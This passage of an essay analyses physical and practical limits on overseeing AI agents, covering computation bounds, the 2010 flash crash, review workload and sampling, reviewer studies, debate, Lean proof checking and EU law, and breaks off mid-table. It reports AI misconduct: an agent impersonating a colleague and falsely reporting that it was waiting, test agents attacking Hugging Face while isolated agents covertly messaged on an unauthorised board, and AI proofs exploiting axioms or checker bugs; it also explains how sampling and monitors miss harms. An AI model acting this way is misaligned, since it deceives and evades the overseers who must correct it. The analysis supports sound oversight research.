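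In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd derives a limit on speed from quantum mechanics. A system with average energy E can do at most 2E/πħ logical operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. He applies this to a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" whose entire mass is converted into energy (E = mc²). HPCwire (2000) gives the result as 5.4258 × 10^50 operations per second. Science News' *Going to digital extremes* compares this with about 10^13 for the best chips of the time.

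An always-correct checker may need 2^m steps for a program with m bits of memory, and as m grows, this number soon exceeds even these limits. The energy figures below assume that each step erases one bit at 310 kelvin.

| Bits of memory, m | Minimum energy for 2^m steps | Time on Lloyd's laptop |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.8 × 10^9 J, about 1,000 kilowatt-hours | Far less than a second |
| 128 | 10^18 J, roughly a year of Britain's electricity | Far less than a second |
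| 150 | 4 × 10^24 J, about nine months of all the sunlight that reaches Earth | 3 microseconds |
| 200 | 5 × 10^39 J, the Sun's whole output for about 400,000 years | 94 years |
| 300 | 6 × 10^69 J, the mass-energy of about 3 × 10^22 Suns | 10^32 years |

Landauer's bound on energy per bit falls with temperature, but cooling a computer from 310 to 3 kelvin lowers it only by a factor of about 100, which offsets the cases added by fewer than seven extra bits of memory. A reversible computer, which avoids erasing information, could in principle get below the bound, but it would still face Lloyd's limit on speed. The effective way around these limits is to avoid going through all the cases, as the solvers for neural networks do.

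Everyday monitoring is far from these physical limits. Suppose a language model with 8 billion parameters reads 100 tokens (word fragments) about each of the agent's 20 actions a second. At two operations per parameter and token, this takes about 3 × 10^13 operations per second, and Lloyd's bound for one kilogram is about 10^37 times higher. Even if every operation erased 100 bits, Landauer's bound would require only about 10 millionths of a watt. A graphics card that does this work draws a few hundred watts, tens of millions of times as much. These bounds can support a good argument against exhaustively checking a large program, but not against monitoring an agent while it runs.

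Energy limits do not explain why people are slow. By the arithmetic in *Does a label survive the loop?*, a brain running on 20 watts could rewrite at most 6.7 × 10^21 bits per second. Real neurons are much less efficient. *Brain activity and cognition* reports that blowfly vision uses around 5 × 10^-14 joules per bit, about 17 million times Landauer's bound. Even at that rate, 20 watts would support 4 × 10^14 bits per second, compared with about 10 for human behaviour. Zheng and Meister regard the gap between what the senses take in and what behaviour uses as unexplained. The human limit is therefore an observed fact that nobody has derived from the laws of nature, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for other overseers.

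### Chaos, and what slowing down can fix

Some physical limits on prediction apply to any overseer. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) point to chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather forecasts, for example, become useless after about ten days. If the error doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days. Quantum mechanics rules out perfect precision, so they argue that even an unlimited intelligence could not make long-range forecasts of such a system.

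Heninger and Johnson mainly discuss what a superintelligence could do, but their argument also applies to overseers. Suppose the firm wants to know whether the agent's new pricing rule will cause a run on some product in three months. If markets are chaotic in the relevant way, neither a reviewer nor a better AI system can find out in advance, however long the review takes. The firm has to introduce the rule gradually and watch what happens. The statistics of a chaotic system are often still predictable, though, even when its exact course is not. Testers can also restart a digital program in a sandbox from exactly the same state, so chaos in the outside world does not prevent them from testing the program's code.

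| Limit | Whom it binds | Does slowing the system remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | Any overseer at that distance | Yes |
| Reaction time of a quarter of a second | People | Yes |
| Reading at tens of bits per second | Each person, though several can share the work | Yes |
| Response times of seconds | Language models set up as in the robot study | Yes |
| Energy and speed ceilings on 2^m steps | Any overseer that has to go through every case | No, for large m |
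| Chaotic growth of errors | Anyone who predicts the outside world | No, but it leaves time to correct mistakes |

Most arguments that AI is too fast for human oversight rest on limits in the first four rows. These limits are real, but each depends on how fast people let the system act.

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. The staffs of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate US futures and securities markets, give the official account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The crash is a useful case for oversight because the trading was too fast for people to supervise each step, and an automatic pause interrupted it.

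A large investor was selling about $4 billion of E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor's algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts for about nine minutes and then began to sell them. Volume rose, so the algorithm sold faster. For the next minute and a half, the high-frequency traders traded contracts back and forth among themselves because there were too few other buyers.

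The algorithm used volume as a sign that the market could absorb more contracts, but much of the volume now came from traders reselling the contracts it had already sold. A person looking at the price might have noticed the problem, but the algorithm did not use the price.

At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. According to the official report, quoted in Drum (2010), selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause, and prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33. SEC (2010) staff slides also date the start of the rebound to the pause. The report's explanation, reproduced on the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), is that a pause gives people time to reassess their strategies and algorithms time to reset their parameters.

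Five seconds is about twenty human reaction times. A trader could have placed or cancelled an order in that time but could hardly have worked out what had caused the crash. The pause was triggered by a fixed rule, without anyone having to decide on it, and gave slower participants more time, much like the robot's on-board stop.

This is one event, and nobody can rerun it without the pause. The exchange also had an interest in its safeguard's success. CME Group (2010) said that its stop logic had operated as designed, and in a longer reply it credited the pause with leading to the recovery. The regulators agreed on the timing, which makes that claim more credible, but buyers might have returned a few seconds later anyway.

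The pause also left two problems unsolved. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the original algorithm kept selling until 2:51, even as the market rose. A second shortage of buyers began at about 2:45 in individual shares, which the exchange's safeguard did not cover. The regulators later worked with the exchanges to introduce pauses for individual shares across all US markets.

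### What slowing down costs

Deliberate delay sacrifices speed, which is often the reason for using a machine. A firm that holds every payment for ten minutes may lose customers who want instant transfers, and a robot that stops whenever it is unsure is hard to work with. Sometimes the delay isn't worthwhile. Suppose holding an action costs $1 in waiting and review, one held action in 10,000 is harmful, and the reviewer catches half of the harmful ones. The firm then spends $20,000 for each harmful action it prevents. This makes sense for an action that could expose every customer's records but not for one that could misplace a $50 refund.

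Wiener doubted the more general assumption that the faster people use new powers, the better. But it may not help for one firm to wait if its competitors don't. A trading firm that pauses for five seconds while others continue will lose money. An exchange that pauses alone may lose customers to other exchanges, but if every exchange has to pause, none loses business by doing so. Misunderstood Finance reproduces CME's reply after the flash crash, in which CME asked for uniform price limits in all equity and equity derivative markets and for mandatory pauses like its own.

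Competition of this kind is a practical limit, because it depends on organisation and rules rather than on the speed of light or of nerve signals. It may still be very hard to remove, since competitors in different countries may not trust each other to wait, and a rule that slows everyone needs somebody to enforce it. A claim that "humans cannot keep up" may therefore be true of the system as firms run it because they have not agreed on a slower pace.

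In some cases, no agreement among users can provide more time for review. A firm must respond to a fast-moving intruder, and a car must brake for a pedestrian, before a person could check the decision. The overseer then has to do most of the work in advance, by choosing the automatic response and testing it. Wiener likewise argued that when a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that nobody can step in before it is complete, people had better be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. Oversight then relies on certification rather than monitoring, so the limits on proof and testing apply.

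## Cost, reviewer time and expertise: practical limits on oversight

When a check is possible and there is enough time for it, somebody still has to do it and somebody has to pay. The firm's two reviewers cannot read the coding agent's 20,000 lines a day, but seven could. The same arithmetic works for any number of agents:

reviewers needed = actions per hour × share reviewed × hours per review

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic figures showing that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. If we assume that each agent takes one action a minute and a person needs 30 seconds to review an action, one reviewer can keep up with two agents. Reviewing every action would then take 15,000 people at any moment, and reviewing a random 1% would take 150.

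The first assumption is probably about right. Anthropic counted more than a billion agent decisions in August, which is roughly one action per agent every 80 seconds if a "decision" is much the same as an action. The second probably underestimates how long a review takes. At five minutes per review, the work would need 150,000 people instead of 15,000.

Agents also work around the clock, while an employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week. Keeping 15,000 posts filled at all hours would therefore take about 63,000 employees and cost about $6.6 billion a year at $50 an hour. Reviewing the 1% sample would take 630 employees and cost about $66 million a year. These limits are practical because a rich enough company could hire all these people, though it is very unlikely that any would.

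Anthropic reduces the human workload by using automated monitors to select cases. One monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. That is fewer than 700 a day, which one person could review in under six hours at 30 seconds each. Another monitor checks transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week, which further automated review narrows to about 50 for people to read. At ten minutes per transcript, reading all the flagged ones would take about 17,000 hours a week, while reading the 50 takes about eight. The reviewers depend on the automated monitoring to pick the right 50.

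### What a sample misses

A random sample is good at measuring common problems. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, Anthropic's agents would take 180 harmful actions an hour in the example above, and a 1% sample would include about two of them. Reviewers who recognised them would know within an hour or so that something was wrong, but the other 178 would have gone ahead. A harmful action that happens only once has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample. If an agent repeats it 300 times, there is a 95% chance that the sample will include it at least once. Sampling therefore works much better for repeated, reversible mistakes than for a single irreversible one.

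Sampling individual actions also hides how they fit together. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A reviewer who saw only one of those reports would probably have found nothing wrong with it.

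Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the median run, the error entered after 18% of the steps and became visible much later. In 72% of the runs, something the agents had seen or written before the failure contradicted the error, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. (Claude annotated the runs, so these percentages depend on one model's reading of them.) Many of the failures were therefore visible to anyone who could compare two steps. But a reviewer who sees a random 1% of actions has only a one in 10,000 chance of seeing both of two particular steps. Reading 1% of runs from beginning to end takes about as much work and keeps the steps together.

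Even a well-chosen sample yields a reliable error rate only if the firm knows how reliable its reviewers are. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that without that knowledge, one human label per output generally isn't enough to determine the system's true accuracy. Suppose reviewers reject 1.6% of the changes they sample. If they never reject a good change but catch only 40% of the bad ones, 4% of all changes are bad. If they catch 60% of the bad ones and wrongly reject 1% of the good ones, only about 1% are bad. To find out which is true, the firm could plant known faults among the changes or have experts review some of them again.

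### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on what happens to review when AI speeds up the work. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the main code. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its goal in the tenth month.

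Compared with early 2025, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. By the workload formula, the share reviewed or the time per review had to fall, unless reviewers worked longer hours. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with at least one comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without any comment stayed at about half of all pull requests, so their number rose with the total.

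In absolute numbers, people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, because the total had tripled. Most of that increase came from having more reviewers, since the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. The number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. It seems that each person did a roughly constant amount of careful reading, and that the extra work went to quick approvals and machines.

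It is less clear that this did any harm. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. The lost reviews may not have been catching much, or the damage may take longer than a few months to appear. The study also covers only one company, chosen partly because conditions there were favourable to AI, and the review figures show changes over time without isolating the effect of AI adoption.

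Human code review has also already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Some people have concluded that humans should stop reviewing code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the instructions that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

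### Choosing where people look

Firms can also reduce the workload by giving agents less freedom. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot use. They found that 68% of the systems run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and that 74% rely mainly on human evaluation. Teams deliberately gave up some capability to keep their agents controllable. Most of the systems (66%) also allow response times of minutes or longer.

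Pausing every ten steps would cut the number of reviewers in the example from 15,000 to 1,500, but only if reviewing ten steps takes no longer than reviewing one. If the reviewer spends 30 seconds on each of the ten, the firm still needs 15,000 reviewers.

Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, largely through their own professional networks, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of industry practice. Practice may also have changed since then. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, Claude Code's longest stretches of work nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45.

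A firm can save more if the agent signals well which of its answers need checking. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. In one, the agent had to work out from a patient's record whether the patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent gave a verdict and said how confident it was, and an oversight policy determined which verdicts went to a clinician. For each system, Chatrath and colleagues looked for the cheapest policy that would make 76% of the final verdicts correct, and tested it on cases they had held back.

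Without human review, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. But to reach the target, people had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and only 29.6% with Sonnet 5. For a hospital with 1,000 audits, that would mean 392 reviews with GPT-5.4 and 296 with Sonnet 5.

Two agents that score the same on a test of accuracy can need very different amounts of review. Suppose each is wrong in 25 cases out of 100, and a clinician checks each agent's 30 least confident verdicts and corrects every error among them. If those 30 include 20 of the first agent's errors, five remain. If they include only eight of the second agent's errors, 17 remain, so the second agent needs much more review to be as reliable as the first.

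The study's percentages are a poor guide to how much review a hospital would need, because a target of 76% still leaves almost one verdict in four wrong, and because Chatrath and colleagues assumed how accurate the clinicians would be instead of measuring it.

### Reviewers who look and still miss the error

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how accurately people review an agent's work. It reports three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm who were somewhat familiar with agents. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser and shows its steps as text and screenshots.

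One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the right answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarising what the agent had done. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the designs, but participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart can show that the agent visited a sensible website without showing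 that it misread the page.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new interface, with links to the evidence for each item. Each participant judged four answers with the old interface and four with the new one, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject an answer with the new interface, compared with 271 seconds with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one, which the researchers do not consider a meaningful improvement.

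The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from correct answers, of which participants rejected two with the old interface and none with the new one. They were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the old one.

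With 12 participants, any of these differences could be partly chance. The speed gain is not statistically significant, and the rise in misplaced confidence barely is. It is harder to dismiss the finding that experienced users, with nearly four minutes per answer, missed almost half of the errors, although the tasks were chosen to be difficult to verify. If each of the 30,000 agents finished one such task an hour, reviewing every result this way would take almost 2,000 people working at all times, and they might still miss nearly half of the wrong results.

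### Attention and skill

Reviewers in an experiment know that they will see errors and that somebody is watching them, but at work errors may be rare and the day long. A person who spent 30 seconds on each unfiltered action by Anthropic's agents would review 960 in an eight-hour day, and would see one that the company's monitor would have blocked about once in 49 working days. People are bad at watching for rare events. In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour.

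*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on how people supervise automation. Users who face repeated permission requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. People also show automation bias, accepting a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots had error rates of around 55% in such situations, even though they had the information needed to catch the error.

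A deadline can turn unfinished review into approval if the system approves by default when time runs out. In the trial described in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), participants had ten minutes to decide whether each court case met a list of requirements. The software marked any requirement they had not reached as satisfied. A firm that automatically merges a change if nobody objects within a day uses the same default, and it will approve more changes unread when its reviewers are busier.

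The decline in reviewers' attention is mostly a practical limit, though one might call it physical because attention depends on human bodies. An organisation can do a lot about it if it spends money and working time. It can rotate reviewers, group requests for permission, or plant known errors to keep people alert and measure how many they miss. Airports plant such errors by inserting images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

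Loss of skill takes longer to appear. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails and a person must take over. The World Economic Forum article gives the AI example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of writing them, and may become worse at noticing when an important clause is missing. It concludes that better AI can weaken oversight. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill.

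It is well established that people lose skills they do not practise. Whether losing the skill of doing a task also leaves them unable to oversee it depends on the task. Somebody who has forgotten how to do long division can still check a quotient by multiplying. But a lawyer checking a contract for a missing clause has to know what ought to be there, because nothing in the contract shows that it is missing. For agents in particular, much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite is users' own reports or comes from other activities, such as essay writing. Measuring the effect directly would mean testing the same reviewers over several years.

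If the argument is right, the remedy is regular practice without AI, just as pilots practice flying without autopilot. A firm whose reviewers spend one day in ten writing code unaided needs about 11% more reviewers. That is a modest increase, but a company that has just doubled everyone's review load may cut practice time first.

### Judging work one could not do oneself

Hiring more reviewers does not help if none of them understands the work, a point Manheim and Homewood made about failures that a reviewer lacks the knowledge to recognise. Whether non-experts can judge something often depends on whether they can see it. In the third study of Magentic-UI, participants often checked the agent's arithmetic, or whether its text matched the screenshots, and missed errors in other parts of the process. One said he could check certain facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete.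 Similarly, a manager who can't program could confirm that a new payment page shows the right total, but would not notice that the code behind it stores card numbers unencrypted.

Researchers have tried to narrow this gap by giving the judge help from AI, for example by having two AI systems debate the answer. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had people answer questions about short stories that only the debaters could read. Judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. The debaters could support their arguments with quotations that software checked against the story, so the judge had some firm facts to rely on. An earlier reading comprehension experiment by Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people only one round of arguments and found no benefit.

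These judges lacked information but not expertise, since any of them could have answered the questions by reading the story. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries that require specialist knowledge. It also recorded judges' beliefs before the debate, so that those who already knew the answer did not count as successes. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. If debate made no difference, a change at least this large would occur in about 3% of experiments. Accuracy on related subtopics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which the paper describes as a transfer of the benefit, but the p-value is 1.0, so this rise gives no statistical support for a transfer.

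A gain of 16 percentage points helps someone who has to decide between experts, but the judges were still wrong about two times in five after the debate. That is far too often for a decision such as whether to give an agent access to the payment records. Judgments made with high confidence after a debate were more reliable than others, so an overseer might act only on those and send the rest to a specialist. This approach would be unwise with a tool like the Magentic-UI interface, which seems to have raised people's confidence in wrong answers.

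AI critics, which point out possible flaws in a piece of work, are another form of help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises two experiments with them. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they saw a model's critiques. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues obtained similar results for code written by AI. But the critics also invented problems. If a critic lists ten problems in a code change and only two are real, a reviewer who needs three minutes to check each one spends half an hour checking them all. A reviewer who does not understand the code may be unable to tell which two are real.

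Saunders and colleagues found that larger models write better critiques but produce work that is harder to criticise. It is therefore uncertain whether AI assistance will keep up with the difficulty of checking AI work as models improve.

Decomposition splits a task into pieces small enough for a person to judge. In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise books by summarising short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People could judge one step at a time without reading the book. For about 5% of the books, the model's summaries matched the quality of human-written ones.

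The method relies on errors being visible within a single piece. If an early summary leaves out that the butler had a key, nobody judging the later summaries can notice the omission. Similarly, one part of a change to the payment software may record amounts in cents while another expects dollars, and two reviewers who each see one part will both approve it. The agent that renamed itself Alex Turner also made this type of error, since the problem was in how its steps connected.

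Much of the expertise problem is practical because the firm could hire or train people who understand the work. If no human understands the work, the firm has nobody to hire. Better tools might still help, but the experiments do not show that they would, because the researchers used questions whose answers they already knew.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after discovering the attack. With the dates and the volume of the agents' messages, we can ask which kind of limit delayed the discovery.

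According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press accounts, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised.

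Nine days passed between the start of the attack and OpenAI's finding. Signal delay and human reaction time are fractions of a second, so neither can explain a delay that long. The messages were also few enough for people to read. At 30 seconds each, reading all 70,000 would take about 580 hours. If the agents had posted them evenly over the three days of the attack, eight people at a time could have read every message as it appeared. One person could have read a random 1% in about six hours.

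The delay therefore came from a gap in oversight. Perhaps nobody was watching the board, or a monitor raised an alarm that nobody followed up or connected with the attack. The dates and the message count do not show which, but more staff, better tools or clearer responsibilities could have addressed any of these problems.

This calculation assumes that the readers already knew where to look. Before July they would have had to watch everything OpenAI's agents were doing, which could easily have taken thousands of people. An automatic alarm would have been much cheaper. Agents that are supposed to be isolated should not exchange messages, so the first message would have been enough reason to alert a person, whatever it contained. Individual steps of the attack may still have been too quick for anyone to stop, which would be a physical limit. But an overseer who noticed on the first day would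 have had about two more days to intervene.

### What EU law requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to override and stop it. It also addresses several of the problems above by requiring that they be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

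These duties do not apply yet. Most were due in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They are now due to apply on 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, including credit and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts.

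The Act requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it sets no general number of reviewers, share of decisions to review or time per review. Suppose a bank's system assesses 5,000 loan applications a day and a careful review takes ten minutes. Reviewing all of them would take 105 people working eight-hour days, and reviewing one in ten would take 11. Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind list what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether they realistically can.

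Separate EU data protection rules restrict decisions that a machine makes alone if they significantly affect a person. According to the World Economic Forum article, regulators have made clear that a token review does not avoid this restriction, because the reviewer needs the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data. If the bank instead split all 5,000 applications among 11 people, they would have about one minute for each, and it would be hard to argue that they were weighing the data.

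## When AI tools help with oversight, and who checks the tools

A bank with 11 reviewers for 5,000 loan applications a day will probably try to hand most of the checking to software. This affects each kind of limit differently. The software is a program, so the theorems about what no program can do apply to it however capable it is. It may still find proofs about particular systems that people would have missed. Human reaction time and reading speed no longer matter, but signal delay still does, and so does the software's own response time, which was several seconds for the cloud models in the robot study. The practical limits change most, because the bank pays mainly for computing time instead of working hours, but it also needs people to check whether the software's verdicts are any good.

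### Cheaper checks and easier questions

Some tools do the same check for less money. For example, a short program can compare the payment software's totals with the bank's ledger, as a clerk used to do. Other tools check something easier than the original requirement. The firm wants to know whether the coding agent's change will ever leak a password, but a test suite shows only whether it leaked one in 500 trial runs. A language model that reviews code approves changes in which it finds nothing suspicious, but a harmful change can look innocent. One way to tell the two kinds of tool apart is to ask whether the tool could work exactly as designed and still approve something that fails the original requirement.

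An AI reviewer may be useful even if it misses some harmful changes. Suppose an agent submits 1,000 changes a day, ten of them harmful, and the reviewer flags nine of the harmful ones and 30 harmless ones. People then read 39 changes instead of 1,000, and one harmful change gets through. That may be worthwhile, but the firm can judge whether it is only if somebody has measured what the tool misses. With one harmful change among 961 approved ones, people would have to read nearly 2,900 approved changes to find about three misses. A tool can also become less effective, as OpenAI reported in September 2026 about monitoring the reasoning that models write out.

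### A small program that checks long proofs

Machine-checked proof is the strongest example of a tool that lets people do the same check with less work. Lean, like the Coq system used for the busy beaver proof, is a language in which a person or an AI system can write both a mathematical statement and its proof. A small program called the kernel then checks every step. As with proof-carrying code, it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof.

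One project on Reservoir, a catalogue of Lean software, reports that eight people and an uncounted swarm of AI agents produced 2,349 verified proofs in less than two weeks. The count is the project's own and doesn't measure whether the theorems were interesting, but nobody had to supervise the agents to know that the proofs were valid.

In August 2026 OpenAI published a 249-page manuscript with solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least a decade. All ten came with Lean proofs, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that a machine can recheck them. An author using Lean can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, but Quartz (2026) reports that the published proofs contained none. A reader who trusts Lean can therefore skip most of the manuscript and read only the formal statements of the theorems and the definitions they use.

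### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's next large release, 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model published in October 2026, was only partly formalised. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

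About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 216 are left for people to check. At 20 hours each, checking them would take one expert more than two years of full-time work, and different results need different experts. OpenAI had already noted in February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that the correctness of proofs in specialised areas is hard to establish without expert review.

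Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after one day because of a wrong sign, which invalidated a central argument and a construction used in two derived papers. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. A proof assistant's kernel would have rejected any step that depended on the wrong sign, so a complete formal version of the argument would have exposed the error before publication.

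Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but few people had read the manuscripts by then. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty in his own field and found that seven were relevant and only one was formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but Infobae reports that he worries about possible serious errors in the majority that nobody has verified in Lean.

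The number of attempts is another reason to worry about convincing but false proofs. Suppose each family answers one problem, so that the model failed on about 3,600. If it wrote a convincing but false proof for 1% of those, the release would contain 36 false results, about a tenth of the families. Human referees might accept many, but the kernel would reject every one that came with a formal proof attempt.

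### What people still have to check

The kernel can check that a proof supports a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Suppose somebody tries to prove that a program handles every sorted list correctly, but defines "sorted" so that only the empty list qualifies. The proof will be easy and valid, but it will show only that the program handles the empty list correctly.

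In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) lists other ways a checked proof can mislead. An AI system may add axioms, each of which must also be trusted. It may place contradictory assumptions before the theorem, such as that a number is both below 3 and above 5. Anything can be proved from such assumptions. It might also exploit a bug in Lean itself. Rute thought in December 2025 that such tricks had been rare so far. A tool called Comparator is supposed to catch them, but he considered it a beta version at best.

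The most prominent mismatch so far concerns OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks that the Lean code describes a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, so the error is probably harmless. But Lean's kernel did not check the paper's argument, so the Lean proof does not guarantee that the paper is correct.

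Checking a proof also doesn't make anyone understand it. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof was correct but had learned very little from it. This matters a lot for mathematics and less for some kinds of oversight. The firm with the payment software can rely on a proof that no password will leak without gaining any insight from it, but it will lack useful insight when it wants to change the software or work out which further properties to ask for. According to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026), the independent mathematicians who advise OpenAI ask for formal proofs wherever possible but still consider human understanding and collective checking necessary.

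Harm is much harder to formalise than a theorem. Mathematicians have spent centuries making their definitions precise, and a theorem about prime numbers depends only on mathematics. A rule such as "the software never connects to an address outside this list" is almost as precise. To formalise "the software never harms a customer", somebody would have to define harm and also describe the customers, their banks and everyone who might misuse the data. If the firm proves only the rule about addresses, the agent could still leak a card number in the comment field of a payment to an approved bank.

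*Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) quotes researchers on verified AI who suspect that it may be impossible even to list the features of the environment that a model would need. But a model that allows for too much can produce so many false alarms that verification becomes useless. Some of this difficulty is practical, since better descriptions take work, but a faster proof checker will not settle people's disagreements about what counts as harm.

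### How well weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones

Without a formal statement, the overseer has to use judgement, and other AI systems can supply some of it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the success of such oversight depends on the abilities of the overseer and the system being overseen. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent.

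| Game | The overseer's task | Which side gains more from general ability | Success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true answer after two AI debaters have argued for three rounds | Overseer | 51.7% |
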